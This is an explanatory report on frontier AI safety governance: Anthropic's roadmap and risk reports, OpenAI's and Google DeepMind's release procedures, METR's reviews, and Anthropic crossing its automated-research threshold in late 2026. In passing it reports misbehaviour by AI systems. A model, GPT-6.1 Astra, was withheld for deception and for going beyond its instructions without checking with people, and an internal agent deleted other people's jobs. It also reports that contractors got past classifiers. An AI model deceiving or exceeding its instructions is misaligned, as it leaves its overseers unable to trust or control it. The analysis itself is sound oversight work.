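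They mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the remaining goals. Williams and Freund object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. The 24 red-teaming comparisons are the most precise result on the roadmap, but Anthropic ran the competitions, built the automated system and scored both. It plans to publish more details. Embedded evaluators could check more, because they could examine the original results and the systems themselves, but Anthropic would have to let them grade the roadmap as well as the models.

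### OpenAI's dates for automated research

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. By "intern" it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, it published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. In mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. Each researcher who ran experiments was also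 running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown greatly over that period.

These figures show that OpenAI relies heavily on its agents, but not that the agents are as good as an intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 days of agent work do not replace 3.1 researchers. A few heavy users may also be raising the average a lot. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the heaviest users spent more than ten times as much on agents as the typical researcher.

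OpenAI's data on finished tasks are more useful. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once, and people still did nearly all the high-level planning. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, since interns need supervision too. Although OpenAI set a clear date, the test was unclear because the company gave no pass mark, such as the share of tasks lasting several days that an agent must complete with at most one correction.

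In September, OpenAI repeated the 2028 date for its automated researcher but attached no dated safety milestone. It admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors with little human help. Instead of setting a safety date, OpenAI says it will slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough. It did so after the Hugging Face breach, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

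Such a pause may not delay the automated researcher much. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power researchers used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but they used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The company can therefore hold back one model while most of its research continues.

A safety milestone tied to the same goal would help. For example, OpenAI could set a date by which its monitoring must catch a stated share of deliberately planted sabotage, and give the automated researcher no new powers until the monitoring reaches that share.

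### Other developers

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published any comparable list of dated safety goals. The three American companies' frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds instead. In March 2026, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's roadmap, but none seems to have done so.

The closest thing to a shared milestone was the promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. It set a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had met it.

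### What makes a milestone informative

Engineers have used roadmaps to plan research since at least the 1970s, when Motorola began drawing them up to match its research to the products it wanted to sell. Robert Phaal, Clare Farrukh and David Probert of Cambridge University described the method in *Technology roadmapping* (2004). A typical roadmap is a chart with time on the horizontal axis and layers for the organisation's aims or markets at the top, its products in the middle, and the technology and research they need at the bottom. Links between the layers show which products depend on which research, so planners can see what else will be late if a project slips.

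Anthropic's roadmap mostly lists what the company expects to have in place by early 2027, when it thinks AI may be automating research. It doesn't link each project to a particular danger, so a reader cannot tell which risks would grow, or by how much, if the monitoring goal were met three months late.

The semiconductor industry used roadmaps on a much larger scale. American chipmakers began a joint roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. They set out the numerical requirements for each new generation of chips, up to about 15 years ahead, and coloured the entries by how ready the technology was. Red marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, so suppliers could see years in advance where a solution was missing.

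AI developers seldom mark their gaps so clearly. On a similar roadmap, OpenAI's admission about recursive self-improvement would be a red entry under March 2028. Anthropic came close to marking such a gap in May, when it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible in time. Chip companies also tried to beat their roadmap's schedule, and new generations began to arrive sooner. A public date for an automated researcher, such as OpenAI's, could encourage competitors to hurry in the same way.

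How much outsiders learn when a company meets a milestone depends on how likely it was to do so even with its safety programme in trouble. To use invented figures, suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the programme is on course. If a programme on course would meet the milestone 95% of the time, and one in trouble 90% of the time, success raises their estimate only to 51%. If the chances are 80% and 20%, success raises their estimate to 80%. In general, success multiplies the odds that the programme is on course by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the chance that a programme on course would succeed and *q* is the chance that one in trouble would.

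Almost any company could have started one to three security projects by April, so meeting that goal is weak evidence about Anthropic's security. The red-teaming result is much better evidence, because Anthropic had described the goal as a research problem and was only moderately confident of solving it. Anthropic met six of its seven closed goals, which is a good record, but several of the six were easy.

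A measurable goal can also displace a more important one. Chipmakers used to name each generation after the size of certain features on the chip, in nanometres. They kept lowering the number even when the features stopped shrinking at the same rate, and by the 2010s the number did not correspond to any particular dimension.

Something similar could happen to Anthropic's roadmap as a whole. The five open goals call for documents, records, security improvements and an investigation system, and it is fairly easy to tell when these are finished. It is harder to tell whether a model has the values its developers intended, so alignment work could lose out to work with a deadline. The goal Anthropic retired mostly measured activity, such as running a check on training data, and the company was probably right to drop a check that found nothing new.

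The same goal contained a better measure, which Anthropic described as a long-term aim. Anthropic wanted serious violations of the constitution that Claude could detect to be rare in real use, except when a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards. It could turn this into a dated goal by setting a maximum rate and letting an outside evaluator examine a sample of conversations. This measure would still miss violations that Claude could not detect, which may be the most dangerous.

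## How the decision to go ahead is made

A frontier developer can release its next model even if it has missed every date on its roadmap, as long as the people responsible for the decision approve. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or internal committees give that approval. The companies differ more in who criticises the evidence beforehand and who can overrule the decision afterwards.

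### From evidence to approval

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, staff who specialise in each danger assess the risks and draft the risk report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and this feedback, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment should continue. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

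The board and the trust usually learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. They could still intervene, since the chief executive answers to the board and the trust can appoint directors.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has power over the rules as well as the models. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees how staff carry it out and receives reports of violations. Anthropic limits this power a little by letting staff report violations to an executive who does not work under the officer, and by allowing complaints about the officer to go to a board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

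Anthropic has used several kinds of reviewer. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal Stress-Testing Team all the text it had removed from the public version, and edited the report after their reviews. In August 2026, it had a copy of its Mythos 5 model compare the draft with internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this took 24 minutes. The model's review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for removing an important incident entirely when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Claude models, but this one could search records that no outside reviewer had seen.

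Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether its protections are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and may do so without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms also gave the committee the power to halt a release that the company's own rules would allow.

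It is less clear who now does the first part of this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body has to approve the safety case for a model that has reached a capability threshold before its general release. The February 2025 version of the framework named three councils that could approve the response to a dangerous ability, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. Google DeepMind has described its procedure in less detail than the other two companies have.

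| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Specialist staff | Staff, in separate reports on abilities and safeguards | Staff, as a safety case |
| Who challenges it | Colleagues and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
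| Who can overrule them | Board | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Google's leadership |
| What the company publishes | Risk report every three to six months, with some text removed, and system cards | System cards | Model cards, and framework reports on some models |

### What a safety case contains

A safety case begins with a claim, which should be specific enough to be proved false. "Releasing this model with these filters will not make small groups significantly more likely to build a known biological weapon" is better than "The model is safe" because it specifies the model, the use and the harm.

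The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing it into smaller claims. For example, a developer might argue that filters block almost all dangerous requests, and that staff find the rest by reviewing records of conversations. Evidence for each smaller claim could include test results and the number of successful attacks by outsiders. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts, such as the possibility of an attack nobody has tried.

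Many of these doubts concern how the parts combine. For example, if filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and reviewers caught 90% of the rest in time, only 1 dangerous request in 1,000 would succeed (1% × 10% = 0.1%). But this calculation is valid only if the filters and reviews fail independently. If one fault can disable both, the chance of a successful attack is at least as high as the chance of that fault.

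Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, so they treated the case as paperwork. An AI company that writes its safety case when a model is finished and customers are waiting could easily make the same mistake.

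Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), an early example from an AI company, argued that the company's protections against weapons misuse met the standard in its policy. In its newer risk reports, Anthropic makes claims about the level of risk. These claims are closer to what the public cares about but harder to check, because readers can no longer compare the protections with a list.

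OpenAI wants to extend the method to training. Its early guidelines, published in September 2026, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intent. The company is still working on a framework that would turn the guidelines into rules.

### An example: weapons misuse in the August report

According to Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risks from both known and new biological and chemical weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones. For known weapons, Anthropic's argument is roughly that its models add little to the chance of a catastrophe because the people who would benefit most from a model's help cannot reliably get it, since classifiers block dangerous conversations. The company supports this with tests in which staff and outsiders try to get around the classifiers.

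thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notices a weakness in that evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute seems to have been much better at finding ways through than Anthropic's other testers. If one skilled team finds far more than everyone else, a still better team might find more again.

The most serious problem was that the blocking classifiers did not run on any contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Many vendors did not screen their workers well enough to stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have let anyone notice, although the two were supposed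 to be separate layers of protection.

Anthropic then searched the old conversations by having Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes.

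The search was reasonable, but it was weakest where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example testing models for harmful answers. That person's conversations would have looked like part of the exercises, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. Even if 35 of the 378 had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

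Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi is less sure that length matters, because a group that has solved every problem except one might need only a single answer. Anthropic did accept that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms, so Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

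Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, and outsiders would probably never have found the gap. But the new rating is hard to interpret. As thezvi points out, the ratings do not appear to have strict definitions, so nobody can say how much more danger there is at "low" than at "very low".

For new weapons, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-funded group tries to build an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the group then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per decade for each group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Ten such groups would give the overall range that thezvi quotes from the report, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

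The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, which shows how little anyone knows. thezvi thinks even the top is too low, and objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. The objection matters because a safety case for a model has to show what the model changes. Still, the numbers let readers find the step they disagree with.

### When the argument depends on competitors

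A company can always argue that its rivals would offer the same dangerous help if it stopped. Anthropic's policy makes this argument about marginal risk harder to use. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone, and the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it.

The rule makes sense because this is the argument executives have most reason to accept, since it lets them continue even when they believe the total danger is high. The trust is a good body to ask because it exists partly to resist commercial pressure, whereas directors have to consider whether Anthropic survives as a business.

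Its weak point is the word "major", because the people who write and approve the report also describe the reasoning behind it and could present marginal risk as a minor consideration. Suppose an executive believes a model's absolute risk is moderate and would accept that only because competitors have similar models. If the report rates the absolute risk as low and mentions competitors only briefly, the decision stays with the two officers. In August, Anthropic rated all the risks it assessed as low in absolute terms, so by its own account it had little need for the marginal argument.

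Since 29 April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic). Anthropic itself must arrange a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge its conclusion. The trust did not request a review of the August report, and thezvi wants it to do so next time.

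### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) provides the best evidence on how sound Anthropic's arguments are. In the section it reviews, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low.

METR had more information than the public. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also drew on an earlier review, in which Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from a public report and answered more than two dozen questions. But METR received only summaries of some important conversations between Anthropic and its staff.

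Anthropic's main evidence on whether Opus 4.6 was near the threshold was a survey of its employees. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that Anthropic could no longer use them to tell. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. If every respondent had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen it, so this answer is a very weak basis for calling a risk "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

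The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stricter protections applied, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five but not the people whose answers were reassuring, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. It then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

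METR also found a gap in the argument, because showing that full automation of research was out of reach did not show that the risk was low. A model might do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Neither kind of evidence helps much with the next approval, since a company deciding whether to release a model has no record of its public use.

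METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections and updated its review on that assumption. Anthropic would clarify that one respondent had not answered the question directly, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These changes would make the report more accurate but leave its argument as weak as before. METR's other recommendations, including a larger survey and more neutral wording, were for future reports.

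The timing limited what the review could achieve. METR started on 6 March, when customers were already using Opus 4.6, and delivered its reviews on 27 April. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not, and it removed nothing. Readers could have learned of a blocked review only if METR was free to mention it, which it was in this case because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way. The current policy is better because it allows formal outside reviewers to publish anything except confidential information. Anthropic also says it will try to have their reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

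### Two models that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to hack. Anthropic feared that attackers would find and exploit software flaws faster than others could repair them, so it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own systems through Project Glasswing. The Next Web reports that the programme found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

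Anthropic's safety framework did not include this criterion and no longer covered cyberattacks. In early April, the company had clarified that it was free to pause in circumstances the framework did not cover, and the Mythos decision was an example. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

A developer can lose control over who uses a model even when it hasn't released the model to the public. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems, and for about two weeks that key gave them access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes. It found no theft of model weights or customer data.

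GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, and OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These faults are especially serious in a model meant to work alone, because there may be nobody watching when it exceeds its instructions.

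OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but it had not published a bar for deception. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and GPT-6.1 failed for a different reason. OpenAI may well have had an internal standard, but outsiders cannot tell whether it set that standard before it saw the results, or whether an earlier model would have passed.

Both decisions look right, and both cost the companies money. thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have generally made good choices about what to release, and expects them to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it does not technically cross a threshold. He also expects them to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, the public is relying mainly on the judgement of a few executives. Two good decisions are weak evidence of what those executives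 would do if a pause threatened their company's survival.

### Decisions that can end a project

Manufacturers have a more formal way to decide whether to continue developing a new product. Robert Cooper, a marketing professor, described it in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). A company divides development into stages, such as investigation, development, testing and launch, and places a gate before each one. The project team must bring specified results to each gate. Senior managers compare the results with criteria they set in advance, then let the project go ahead, end it, put it on hold or send it back for more work. The same managers control the budget, so a project they reject gets no money for the next stage.

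Cooper later complained that many companies had gates "with no teeth". They held the meetings and checked the documents, but hardly ever ended a project. Stopping a project is even harder for AI developers, because an unsafe model could be their most profitable product, at least until something went wrong. Managers in an ordinary company want to stop a bad product because it would lose money, whereas managers at an AI developer have to give up income mainly for the benefit of other people.

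By Cooper's definition, a gate needs written criteria and must come before the next stage. The table compares the main decisions on those two points.

| Decision | Criteria published in advance | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy: release of a model at the weapons threshold | A list of required protections | Before release |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy: public release | A recommended standard of argument, with no pass mark | Approval before release, but the next full risk report may come months later |
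| Anthropic, 2026 policy: internal use of a much riskier model | None for the internal review | Short review before wide use; public analysis up to 30 days after the company recognises the risk |
| OpenAI: moving from research to internal use, and from internal use to release | A safety review, without detailed pass marks | Before each move |
| OpenAI: continuing a large run of reinforcement learning | Early guidelines | Before continuing, once OpenAI adopts the rule |
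| Google DeepMind: general release of a model at a threshold | A safety case showing manageable risk | Before release |

Anthropic's 2025 rule came closest to setting a firm condition for going ahead, because it listed protections and committed the company to wait until they were in place. The risk reports that now serve much of this purpose are published on a schedule, so a new model may arrive between two of them. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes an analysis of that model's risks. Reviewing risks every few months can catch problems that a release review would miss, such as the contractor traffic, but by then the model is already in use.

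Internal use is harder to control because a company learns most about a model by using it. Before Anthropic put its unreleased Model 2 to wide internal use, staff reviewed the risks and first tried it in places with better controls. thezvi welcomes this, but notes that the review was much shorter than one for a public release, consisted mostly of discussions and relied largely on tests of earlier versions. He suggests that the fuller review might belong before internal use, which could be the bigger danger. An incident in the August report is a reason to take that possibility seriously. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Staff noticed only when the agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

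The safety reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cover internal use as well as release, so their basic structure is Cooper's. During training, OpenAI depends more on controls that work continuously. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These controls would have been very useful in the Hugging Face breach, but they are meant for emergencies. Someone still has to decide whether a training run that is behaving normally should continue.

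OpenAI has so far relied on judgement to decide whether to go ahead, as when it paused its largest planned run in August. It now proposes shared limits, and the first check under them would be on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This check would restrict capability itself, and could stop a developer before it had a finished model to sell. OpenAI has not yet specified where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.

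## A threshold reached: Anthropic in the autumn of 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. In August, it had believed that AI was making its research less than twice as fast. In between, evaluators from METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and Anthropic twice rewrote what it told investors about its rate of progress.

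### The August estimate

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the new code in the company's production software, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version of the report, which METR read. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But it added that it "seems plausible" the overall factor was already above two.

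Anthropic also had to judge how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It was fairly confident that other factors had caused the acceleration in 2025. But it believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

### What METR found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try them itself. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

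METR published two documents on 5 November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

METR took the figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are measures that should change before the finished models do, from the private report. It calculated that these figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

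A company working at 1.97 times the normal rate makes two years of progress in a year and about six days. In the example in Anthropic's policy, effective computing power would grow 76-fold in a year at that rate, compared with 81-fold at double the normal rate. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart, so Anthropic's public wording was accurate but gave a misleading impression of how close the company was to the threshold. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it in July.

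The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the situation three months later. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results testers can grade. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

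Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

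When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. The earlier period may also have been a slow one for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the acceleration since. This matters because the threshold's baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained progress.

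Anthropic's unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. The public models alone could be explained by one large jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Newer internal models made that explanation less plausible, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders who could see only released models therefore lacked some of the best evidence.

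### Whether twice as fast was enough

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on METR's public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy, under which the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling and AI need only be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it.

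Anthropic's policy also requires it to compare its progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and on that comparison the case is less clear. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, and staff mentioned hiring among the other causes. Suppose that progress is exactly twice as fast as before and that AI supplies 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the rate by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. To pass this comparison too, Anthropic would have to progress at 2.4 times the old rate. The estimates are too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had met its own definition in October, but on METR's central figures it had not clearly done so.

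Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. In Anthropic's example, if computing power only triples in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for total growth to reach 81-fold. At the normal threefold gain a year, that is three years of progress on algorithms in one. Using a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as normal.

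But AI does not give researchers more computing power for experiments. In a simple model where researchers' work and experiments matter equally, researchers have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as fast to triple it. They also use up the easiest ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks AI may now have to make researchers about ten times as fast, though she calls this very uncertain.

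In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. If such gains keep compounding, Cotra's simplest projection reaches superintelligence within a year. She calls the projection naive, and it would fail if good ideas or computing power became scarce enough.

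Mowshowitz did not find METR's results surprising, but was surprised that METR did. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks earlier, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. That makes its conclusion a little more convincing, since the team was not trying to confirm what it already believed.

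### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, an analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for thinking that AI was now the main cause of the acceleration. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify where they depended on redacted material.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

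The explanation is reasonable, since describing how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same and make the underlying danger worse. But it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

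Publishing everything would have let other experts look for mistakes, as METR did with the February report. But it would not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers who saw it were still very uncertain.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the same weeks. American companies must first file a prospectus that describes their business and its risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so companies have a strong reason to mention any risk that could matter, including some they would not otherwise announce. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion.

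Anthropic filed the first version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Zinner compared it with the next two versions and with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | First prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one until afterwards in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
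| 9 November | System card | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the second amendment, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it did not add a claim that one had. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. This is consistent with the prospectus because the card covers a single model, while the company can also meet the threshold through its overall rate of progress.

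Anthropic had a good reason to use forecasts. It told investors that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and by the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the model may already be helping to build its successor.

Anthropic's forecasts are difficult to check, though. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the material it had removed from METR's assessment five days earlier. The public therefore learned that Anthropic had met the threshold but did not see enough of the evidence to judge the decision.

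Anthropic may also have been late in announcing that it had crossed the threshold. If METR's less likely but plausible reading is right, the company had crossed it by 15 July, almost four months before it said so. At the rate of improvement METR reported in November, the length of software tasks that AI could complete would have roughly doubled in that time.

On 12 November, Zinner found no separate notice of the announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where people interested in safety would normally look. The latest dated entry on the policy page was the August risk report. Anthropic did tell investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow.

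### What the policy required

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. It might have done so before February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that month. Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay applies only if no competitor is close to automating AI research, and Anthropic could hardly have been confident of that after OpenAI's September announcement about its research intern.

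The policy lists five measures that Anthropic plans to take at this threshold but sets no deadline for them. The table shows the company's progress by early December.

| Planned measure | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete ambitious security projects | First phase of the mock research environment broadly achieved; prototype for checking which model produced an output built |
| Record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats | Unfinished; due on 1 January 2027 |
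| Assess models' alignment systematically, and test the methods used | Assessments included in system cards; tests on deliberately misaligned models less extensive than planned |
| Find more weaknesses in filters than outsiders do | Achieved for biological weapons; no comparison reported for chemical weapons |
| Publish risk reports on all this, with outside review | METR reviewed the section on automated research in the August report; further reports promised |

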